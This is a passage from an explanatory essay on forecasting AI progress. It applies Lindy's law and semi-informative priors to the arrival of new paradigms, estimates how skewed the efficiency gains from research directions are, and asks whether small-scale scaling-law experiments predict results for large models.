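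The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time used as a trial. In an example from Sevilla and Erdil, a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. The chance of another decade without one is 67 per cent if a trial is a decade and 52 per cent if it is a year. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50 per cent, the figure Lindy's law gives directly.

Davidson replaces Laplace's assumptions with four choices: when to start counting, what a trial is, how likely success was on the first trial, and how quickly failures should change that estimate. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because common sense and historical cases guide the choices. Suppose the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N. At the speed of updating he prefers, this implies a 50 per cent chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. After n failures, the chance of getting through t more trials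 without success works out as:

P(no success in the next t trials) = (N − 1 + n) / (N − 1 + n + t)

This is Lindy's law with N − 1 added to the age. N − 1 is how long the forecaster expected success to take before anyone had tried, and Lindy's law in effect sets it to zero.

Adding a typical wait to the transformer's age makes a large difference to the forecast for another advance of its size. The transformer is 9 years old and came seven years after deep learning. If a forecaster takes seven years as the typical wait, the chance of such an advance within three years falls from 25 to 16 per cent. Deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, and using that gap instead gives 5 per cent.

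Davidson used four reference classes to estimate how soon AGI might arrive. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. All 11 of his examples succeeded, after a median of 75 years, so he adjusted for the failures missing from the sample. The best data came from notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, though he considered them the least relevant class. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 for AGI, and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects that AGI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because the result depends on the chosen inputs and hardly at all on dividing research into trials.

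### Years, researchers or compute

A calendar year is a poor unit if far more research happens in a year now than in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1 per cent increase in the compute used for the largest training run. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers and 15 per cent when he counted compute. Part of the rise from 8 to 15 per cent came from also considering a much later starting date, when computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable.

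Measuring effort in percentage increases avoids the absurd forecasts that absolute amounts can produce. Spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If that pace had continued and every dollar counted as a trial, about 97 per cent of all trials made by the end of the next three years would take place within those three years. Lindy's law would make a new transformer-sized advance in that time almost certain. If researcher-years are the trials instead, and the workforce grows by 11.4 per cent a year, as the number of AI papers did over the two decades before 2019, the chance is 38 per cent rather than 25.

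If a trial is a percentage increase and the cumulative total grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials. Lindy's law then gives the same forecast as it does when counting years, whatever that rate is, unless growth speeds up or slows down. Davidson's estimates rise because he compares AI with other fields of research, whose workforces have typically grown more slowly.

### Do waits for new paradigms follow Lindy's law?

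Nobody has shown that they do. Alexander assumes the necessary distribution to get his 22 per cent, but says he doesn't know what it would mean for AI. The law has passed some tests. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott used the random-moment argument to give 95 per cent ranges for how long 44 Broadway plays would run and how long 313 world leaders would stay in power. Ord reports that by 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within their ranges, and about 94 per cent of the leaders had left power within theirs. But the ranges are wide, running from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for the transformer means between 12 weeks and 351 years.

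Ord also shows that a good record of this kind proves little, because Lindy's law can be right on average and still be useless in each case. Suppose that in every year of a person's life, someone guesses that the person will live as long again as they already have. Over a whole population, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, as the law predicts. But the guesses give a one-year-old one more year to live and a 90-year-old another 90.

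A better defence is that the law can follow from ignorance. Suppose new paradigms arrive at a constant but unknown rate, which could be very low. Each year without one is evidence that the rate is low, so the expected wait grows even though nothing about the research has changed. Ord proves that over long periods this leads to the same formula. The effect fades if the rate can't be below some minimum, and any further knowledge, such as the lengths of earlier gaps, generally changes the answer. Forecasters know some of those gaps, so they ignore useful information if they use only the time since the last landmark.

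Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts to beat records in nine areas, including 385 AI tasks. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one tended to take. In their model, the chance that the wait exceeds a given multiple of the time since the last record has exactly the form of Lindy's law. But they measured time in attempts rather than years, and most of their records are small improvements. For radical innovations, the same model measures the wait against all attempts since work on the task began, not just those since the last record. The model would put the chance of a radical advance in the next three years at only 4 per cent if we count in years from 1956, or 28 per cent if attempts grow as fast as AI papers did.

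A new paradigm may instead need several ingredients, in which case it becomes more likely as the wait goes on. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) includes such a model, in which a buyer replaces a technology only after k separate improvements have accumulated. The model describes buyers, and nobody has fitted it to AI breakthroughs, but it shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed pattern. If a transformer-sized advance needed four ingredients and took seven years on average, the chance of one within three years, after nine years of waiting, would be 64 per cent. That calculation requires knowing the number of ingredients and how fast they arrive. Davidson tested multi-step models in which the number of remaining steps was unknown, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his simpler model's.

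The moment of observation may not be random either, because people ask about AI timelines more when the field is moving fast. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of people asking grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. AGI would then be closer than Lindy's law suggests, but only if today's forecaster is a random member of that group.

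Hindsight also affects the list of landmarks. Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, so an equally important idea published in 2024 might not be on anyone's list yet, and the time since the last landmark could be shorter than it looks. But recent advances may also look larger now than they will in twenty years, which would make landmarks seem more frequent than they are. Choosing landmarks by measured size would reduce the problem, and *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* tries this with the transformer's compute-equivalent gain.

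People who know the field can also disagree with Lindy's law. In November 2025, 19 forecasters answering a 2024 question on Metaculus gave a 98 per cent chance that transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027, while Lindy's law implied 88 per cent. The forecasters could see that no rival was close, and in June 2026 *From AGI to ASI* still described the current paradigm as large transformers.

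### Harder ideas, more researchers

If researchers find the easy ideas first, each paradigm should take more work than the last. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halved about every 13 years before language models gave it a recent boost. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. Growth in AI papers partly supports him, since offsetting a halving every 13 years takes growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, and AI papers grew twice as fast. Alexander expects progress to speed up further once AI systems contribute to the research, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

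That reply assumes that extra researchers pursue different ideas, but Lu and colleagues have evidence that they don't. They measured how unevenly keywords were distributed across 7.2 million computer-science papers, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The figure was stable for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. Of the moves researchers made between AI, computer systems and theory, 54 per cent ended in AI. New terms became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, but each increase faded, and the number of terms in active use fell more steeply after the second. Lu and colleagues conclude that a dominant paradigm uses up the variety of ideas from which researchers could build its successor.

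Their measure crudely counts every noun that appears in enough abstracts as an idea, and a field can make important discoveries while using fewer new words. The gaps on Alexander's list have also shrunk, from 43 years to seven, five and two, although hindsight may exaggerate this. There is good evidence that research has become more concentrated, but only weak evidence that the next paradigm will take longer as a result.

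### Will labs switch paradigms only when scaling stops?

Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's law, that labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while labs try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume at about the same rate. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate the current trend even if language models can't reach AGI.

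*From AGI to ASI* also expects new paradigms to arise mainly when the current one reaches its limits, though it calls predicting them nearly impossible. For technology in general, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* finds it reasonable that people ignore alternatives while a dominant technology still has room to grow, but doubts that the many smaller innovations, which depend on and compete with one another, would all arrive one after another in this way.

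Reasoning models arrived while larger pretraining runs could still lower the loss, as GPT-4.5 later showed. Alexander could answer that reasoning models extend language models rather than replace them, so they were never a risky bet. But he counts them as a landmark, and without them and the similar step of training on human ratings, his list would have only one landmark since 2010. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that there is another architecture to find that will be as big a gain as the transformer was over its predecessor.

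The prediction of a quick recovery depends on what alternatives labs have in reserve. Lu and colleagues agree with Alexander that the seeds of the next breakthrough are "almost certainly already in the field", but think current incentives lead researchers to overlook them. A neglected idea may also need years of work before it can compete. Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and points out that the necessary compute now exists. That would shorten the time spent scaling up, but researchers would still have to develop training methods, which takes years of working with an architecture. Recovery is likely to take longer the less labs invest in alternatives while scaling still works.

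Sometimes a paradigm has no successor, as with the airspeed record after the ramjet. AI companies have much stronger reasons to fund one than aircraft builders had, but funding doesn't guarantee that a better method exists or that anyone will find it in a few months.

Alexander's two arguments also imply different forecasts. If labs switch only when scaling stops, as his second argument holds, the transformer's age is irrelevant, and a new paradigm within three years is no more likely than an end to scaling in that time. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 30 per cent chance of ending within three years. That is close to the 25 per cent from his first argument, but strong evidence that scaling will continue until 2030 would reduce the second estimate almost to zero and leave the first unchanged.

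## How large is the gain from one research direction likely to be?

A new paradigm could make training twice as efficient or a hundred times as efficient, so a forecaster needs a prior on the size of the gain as well as one on how long the paradigm will take to arrive. The prior on size should be heavily skewed, because most research directions give little or no gain and a few give most of the total.

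The skew arises partly because researchers drop ideas that make training worse. This limits the worst outcome to no gain, but there is no similar limit on how large a gain can be. For a large gain, a method also has to work, affect a large part of the cost of training, keep working at scale and combine well with methods already in use. If these factors multiply, a direction that does well on all of them will produce a much larger gain than one that fails on any.

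### The typical direction and the average one

Suppose a field tries 20 directions, with these invented results:

| Number of directions | Compute-equivalent gain of each | Share of the total gain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1× | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1× | 11 |
| 2 | 1.5× | 19 |
| 1 | 20× | 70 |

The median gain is 1×, which means no improvement. The average is 2.0×, and 19 of the 20 directions are below that. Without the best direction, the average drops to 1.08×.

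The last column uses logarithms because compute-equivalent gains multiply when researchers combine methods. Two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, so each counts as half of it. The gains in the example multiply to 72×, and the best direction accounts for 70 per cent of that on the log scale.

The median is useful for judging whether a particular direction will produce a worthwhile gain, and the average is useful to a lab that can try all 20. But the average is much harder to estimate from experience. A forecaster who has seen ten of these directions, picked at random, has a 50% chance of having missed the best one, and in that case would estimate the average at about 1.08×.

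### What made language models cheaper to train

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but that progress could have come from hundreds of small improvements or a handful of large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the changes responsible.

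Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system to learn how much it contributes. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older or rival version, and measured how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87× |
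| A newer optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's values (AdamW) | 1.67× |
| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for rescaling the signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

None of these changes reached 2×, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gives 21.7×. But at this small scale, the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit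 it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Two other changes, the transformer itself and the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, account for most of the total. Under the Chinchilla law, developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, whereas under an earlier law they had put more of the increase into model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters and extrapolated the difference to the compute budgets of 2023. They calculated the Chinchilla gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each law in its day. At 2023 budgets, the transformer was worth 352×, Chinchilla 3.7× and everything else 2.6×, or about 3,360× in all. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, and the two changes together account for 88 per cent.

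The 352× is very uncertain because the transformer's gain depends on scale, and the 2023 figure comes from extending a trend in tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in slope between the two architectures by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though the two big changes still supplied most of it. Their original total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× they set out to explain. If small, unlisted changes made up the whole shortfall, the transformer's share would drop to 59 per cent, and the gains would still be very concentrated.

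### Data against model design

The ablations all used one body of text, so they couldn't detect gains from better data. Patel and Han's experiment did test for them, and found a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes. It starts in 2019, so it leaves out the arrival of the transformer, the largest item on Gundlach and colleagues' list. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is roughly what a list of modest changes would give.

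The expected gain depends heavily on how broadly a research direction is defined. The 12.0× gain from "better data" combines six years of separate advances and averages about 1.5× a year. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted and contained only about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. A single filtering technique is likely to deliver a far smaller gain than data improvements as a whole.

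Patel and Han also found that gains from data and from recipes hardly interact. The sum of the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. A forecaster can therefore estimate the two separately, but can't safely do so for the components in the ablations.

They give several reasons why their result may not hold for large models:

- A small model has little capacity, so it matters a great deal what developers put into it. A large model may be able to absorb mediocre text and still pick out what is useful.
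- Strict filtering leaves less text, so developers must train on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality.
- Developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla law recommends, to make the finished models cheaper to run, and this makes the shortage worse.
- Many improvements to model design don't save compute at a given size. They stop large training runs from breaking down, or from running out of memory, and so make bigger budgets usable at all.

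A small experiment would show almost none of the value of that last kind of improvement. Patel and Han add that curating a fixed supply of text has limits, so future gains may depend on synthetic data (text generated by models), which they didn't test.

### A public record of gain sizes

Labs rarely publish the size of each improvement they make, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun does. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) documents the contest, in which entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but not the data.

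The first 20 improvements cut training time from 45 minutes to 2.9 minutes. The median improvement made training 9 per cent faster and the mean was 15 per cent, so the distribution is skewed, though far less than in the invented example. Five of the 20 accounted for 59 per cent of the total speed-up, measured in logarithms. Entrants had set 82 records by April 2026, and the gains from the 19th record onwards were smaller, averaging about 1.3 per cent each, with none above 8 per cent.

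METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. METR graded how non-obvious each idea was and traced where it came from.

| Kind of idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Shallow or moderate | about 21× |
| Deep or breakthrough | about 1.5× |
| | |
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
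| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× |

More original ideas did not reliably produce larger gains. The contest's best-known invention, the Muon optimizer, made training 26 per cent faster, and developers later used it in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, made training 43 per cent faster. But the hard work of writing that library had already been done elsewhere, so the comparison also depends on who gets the credit for outside research.

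The record is good evidence about ordinary improvements but not about exceptional ones. The largest single gain is 1.47×. But the rules fix the data, the hardware and the target, which excludes gains from new kinds of data or from methods that help only in huge training runs. Some entries also combine several ideas, which overstates the gain from a typical idea.

### The attempts that nobody recorded

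The contest's history contains only successes, because an idea that fails doesn't set a record. The ablations also cover only successes, because Gundlach and colleagues tested components that the field had already adopted. A prior taken directly from either source would therefore estimate the gain from an idea that works, but the forecaster doesn't yet know whether the idea will work.

The contest's records leave out ideas that failed. In a later study of the same contest, METR (2026) interviewed two contributors with 25 records between them, who said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One recalled tinkering for about 20 hours before seeing the first sign of one record, and spending about 20 more on dead ends around another. If nine ideas failed and produced no gain for every one that set a record, the median gain across all ideas would be zero and the average would fall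 from 15 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

Experiments with AI agents come closer to a complete count of attempts, because software logs each one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer, the starting values and some settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of 2 per cent. Many of those runs only retuned a setting, so the agents tested fewer than 10,000 separate ideas, but a single entry in a table of records can still take thousands of runs to produce.

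Choosing the best of many variants also exaggerates the gain. If 650 useless variants are each measured with a random error of about 0.3 per cent, the best will appear to give a gain of nearly 1 per cent. In METR's trials, two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to be making progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and kept a gain of about 1 per cent after retesting. The contest's maintainer judged that only about half of that gain came from changes worth accepting, because other changes were fitted too closely to the exact target.

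### Jumps in other technologies

AI has produced few paradigms, so forecasters also look to other fields. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends for sudden jumps, from bridge spans to the temperature of superconductors. It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity that had been growing by two a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year jump. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

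| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps. On average, such jumps supplied 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, or 38 per cent in trends that had at least one. These shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked where they expected jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that they began by collecting about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden.

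The researchers found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 13 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six trends closer to a product's overall performance. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years' progress in energy per unit of weight, but it is unclear whether they improved cost-effectiveness at all. An AI research direction might likewise greatly improve results on one benchmark but improve general capability much less.

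A direction can also be very important without causing a jump. AlexNet, which helped start the deep learning era, was less than a ten-year jump in image-recognition error, although only two earlier years of competition data were available for comparison. Airspeed had one jump of 19 years, in 1956, but the average yearly gain then rose from 16 miles per hour to 129. Most of the benefit came from this steeper trend, which a count of jumps does not measure. This helps explain why the transformer can account for 72 per cent of an efficiency gain spread over a decade while large jumps account for only 14 per cent of progress in AI Impacts' trends.

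In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Sood and Tellis (2005) tested whether individual technologies follow a single S-curve by tracking the performance of 14 technologies in four markets. They argued that some earlier support for the idea rested on circular definitions, and their own results contradicted it. Performance typically rose in irregular steps, with long flat periods followed by sharp improvements. A forecaster who measures a direction's gain at its first plateau may therefore miss most of it. OpenAI's pretraining results look more like these steps than a single S-curve, since they hardly changed for almost three years and then improved rapidly.

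Algorithms in other fields seem to have improved more gradually. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found mostly incremental improvements that formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years. She warned that her estimates were optimistic, since fields with fast progress and good measures attract more attention. More recent figures in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) look similar. Four yearly releases of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, brought speed-ups of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent.

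A long run of small gains is still weak evidence against a large one. METR's collection includes the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That step was about fifty times as large as the previous six combined, and nobody could have inferred its size from them.

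### From this record to a prior

Before using the record to set a prior for a research direction, a forecaster has to specify what the direction includes, how the gain is measured, and the date by which it should arrive. "Synthetic data, in compute-equivalent gain, by the end of 2028" is specific enough. "Better data" is too vague because it could mean a gain of 1.1× or 12×.

The gains from adopted methods then give a starting distribution. Gundlach and colleagues' list has nine entries: the six ablations, Chinchilla, the transformer, and mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, and other studies estimate their gain at no more than 2×. Seven of the nine gains were 2× or less, one was 3.7×, and one was 352×.

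Correcting for survivorship means multiplying these proportions by the chance that a direction gets adopted at all. Nobody knows that chance, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Outcome | Adopted methods (per cent) | If one direction in three succeeds | If one in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | – | 67 | 90 |
| Up to 2× | 78 | 26 | 8 |
| Between 2× and 10× | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 10× or more | 11 | 4 | 1 |

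The bottom row depends on a single case, the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth about 10× in pretraining compute. Adding them to the list would raise the figures in that row to about 7 and 2 per cent. But both cases were selected because they turned out to be important, so even the row's current figures may be too high for a direction chosen without hindsight.

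The average is even less reliable. If one direction in ten succeeds, the average gain is about 5×, and nearly all of that comes from the small chance of another gain as large as the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues give a range for the transformer's gain, and across that range the average could be anywhere from 1.6× to 43×. A forecaster should therefore report the chance that the gain will pass thresholds such as 2× and 10×, and treat any average as a guess about the extreme cases.

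The sizes also need to be reduced because gains overlap. In the ablation study, the actual combined gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a log scale. At that ratio, a method that gives a 2× gain when tested alone would give about 1.6× in a system that already contains the others. Results chosen as the best of many noisy trials need a further reduction unless an independent test has confirmed them.

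The success rate has to match the direction's stage of development. One in ten might suit an idea that exists only in a paper, but it is too low for a method that has already passed several rounds of testing. The 90 per cent chance of no gain includes many ideas that would have failed those tests.

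## Can small experiments show what a method will do at large scale?

A prior based on past methods can't distinguish a good idea from a poor one of the same kind. Labs try to do so by testing each idea on small models first, which takes very little compute. Developers usually increase the training data along with the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

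Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the AI company uses small experiments to choose changes to its pretraining. For each proposed change to the model, optimizer or data, Magic trains three models, the largest with about 100 times the compute of the smallest. Researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from compute, to the results and extend it to larger compute budgets. They keep the change if the formula predicts that it will help at those budgets. They also train a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and at full scale every few months. The latest full-scale run cost about $4 million. Tens of changes made Magic's pretraining 505 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, although the company started from a recipe whose larger runs kept breaking down.

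### Shifts and slopes

The usual scaling law for pretraining loss is a power law:

L(C) = E + K × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody could predict every word of a text. K sets the size of the remaining loss, and α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

A new method that lowers K without changing α shifts the curve. It needs the same fraction of the old compute at every scale, so its compute-equivalent gain is constant. A method that changes α changes the slope of the curve, so its gain grows or shrinks with the size of the run.

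Suppose, using invented values, that an old method has E = 1.7, K = 1 and α = 0.1, with compute C measured in units of 10^20 operations. A "shifted" method has K = 0.933, which is 2^(−0.1), so it always needs half as much compute as the old method. A "steeper" method has K = 1.072 and α = 0.12, so its gain is 0.5 × C^0.2.

| Compute (operations) | Loss, old method | Loss, shifted | Loss, steeper | Gain, shifted | Gain, steeper |
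|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.700 | 2.633 | 2.772 | 2× | 0.5× |
| 10^22 | 2.331 | 2.289 | 2.317 | 2× | 1.3× |
| 10^25 | 2.016 | 1.995 | 1.969 | 2× | 5× |

In the smallest test, the steeper method needs twice as much compute as the old one. It matches the old method at about 3 × 10^21 operations and overtakes the shifted method only at 10^23. The shifted method's advantage in loss falls from 0.067 to 0.021, but its compute gain stays at 2× because a given improvement in loss takes far more compute at large scale. Researchers therefore need to convert losses into compute before deciding whether a method's advantage is fading.

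A lab that tested the steeper method at 10^20 and 10^22 operations could extend the trend in the method's gain and predict 5× at 10^25. But the extrapolation magnifies errors. If the lab mismeasured the two gains by 10 per cent in opposite directions, it would predict either 3.4× or 7.3×. Errors of this size are easy to make, because a 2 per cent change in loss can mean a 40 per cent change in estimated compute, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

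### Methods that look useless in small tests

A method is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with an example that uses invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts models give a gain of 1.1× at 10^20 operations and 4× at 10^25.

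If the gain in his example rises along a power law, the new method's α is only about 11 per cent higher than the old method's. Tests at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations would show gains of 1.1×, 1.4× and 1.8×. A lab that ran only the first test might decide the method wasn't worth pursuing, even though the three results together would give it good reason to continue.

A failure in one small test is weak evidence against a method, and whether its gain grows or shrinks with scale can matter more than the size of the gain in any one test. But labs can't test every failed idea at large scale, since most would fail there too. It makes sense to spend more on ideas whose gains grow with scale, and on those with a specific reason to need it. For instance, a method that helps a model use very large amounts of text does little for a model trained on a small amount.

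Scale-dependence also affects timing. A method can be known for years before training runs become large enough to benefit from it, and the transformer's estimated gain depended heavily on scale. When a method was invented may therefore be a poor guide to when it will produce gains. If growth in compute slows, methods that depend on scale will deliver less, even if researchers keep inventing them at the same rate.

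Davidson shows how this can affect a company's estimates of its own progress, again with invented numbers. Suppose the company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it. The new methods seem to reduce the compute needed by about 3×. But at the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, they might reduce it by only 2.5×, and the rest of the gain exists only because the company trained a bigger model. He guesses that labs use the first calculation, and that the error is small because they repeat it every few months, before compute has grown much.

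### Optimizers whose advantage shrank

Gains can also shrink with scale. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, and that it could remove some features most language models have without harming large runs.

The best-documented case concerns optimizers. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and inventors of rivals have often reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss. They then calculated how much more text AdamW would have needed to match each rival's loss.

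Much of the claimed advantage came from a badly tuned AdamW. Many earlier comparisons used GPT-3's settings, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. The speedup from the best rivals, including Muon, fell from about 1.4× at 100 million parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

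They also found that stopping a test early can be misleading, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse in the last part of training, when the optimizer usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. Muon was the best choice with up to four times the text that the Chinchilla law recommends, but two other optimizers did better at eight times.

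### Is the slope a property of the method?

Later work suggests that the shrinking gain came partly from how researchers chose settings for the larger models. Tuning a large model thoroughly takes too much compute, so researchers tune small ones and use a rule to adjust the settings as models grow. Qiu and colleagues worked out such rules for several optimizers. Using these rules, Muon and two other optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

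Results at larger sizes also favour Muon and its variants. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that one variant, MuonH, was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower, although researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW on both loss and benchmarks when training a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, while processing twice as much text per batch. AdamW tends to become unstable with such large batches, so a small experiment that doesn't need them would miss this advantage of Muon.

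These results show that a fitted slope depends on a method's settings as well as on the method itself. A better rule for choosing the settings can turn a gain that shrinks with scale into a constant one. The results don't directly refute the forecast for 7 billion parameters, because MuonH is a different optimizer and the 72-billion-parameter run used different conditions.

Poor tuning can also hide a gain that grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon that changes how strongly training pulls the model's parameters towards zero. Comparisons without proper tuning overstated the variant's benefit roughly tenfold and showed it shrinking as models got larger, whereas the properly tuned benefit grew. That trend rests on three model sizes, the largest with only 94 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about a frontier model.

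### How far can a good fit reach?

Lourie and colleagues argue that small models are considered unreliable mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

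Lourie and colleagues then tested whether a transformer should rescale its signals before or after each processing step, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated from ablations that rescaling before each step gives a 1.87× gain. Lourie's team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Rescaling before each step performed better at the sizes tested and was also easier to tune.

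Far beyond those sizes, the predicted better design depended on E, the loss that compute can't remove. If each design had its own E, the extrapolated curves crossed and rescaling afterwards eventually had the lower loss. If both had the same E, rescaling before kept the lower loss. Small models' losses are so far above E that they contain little information about it, and estimates from different samples of runs varied widely. Lourie and colleagues could extrapolate well over about a tenfold increase in size, and they advise against choosing a design by its predicted final loss.

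### Fitting S-curves to reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can keep falling for a very long time, but in RL the usual measure is the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves around that point. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

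Some design choices changed the ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
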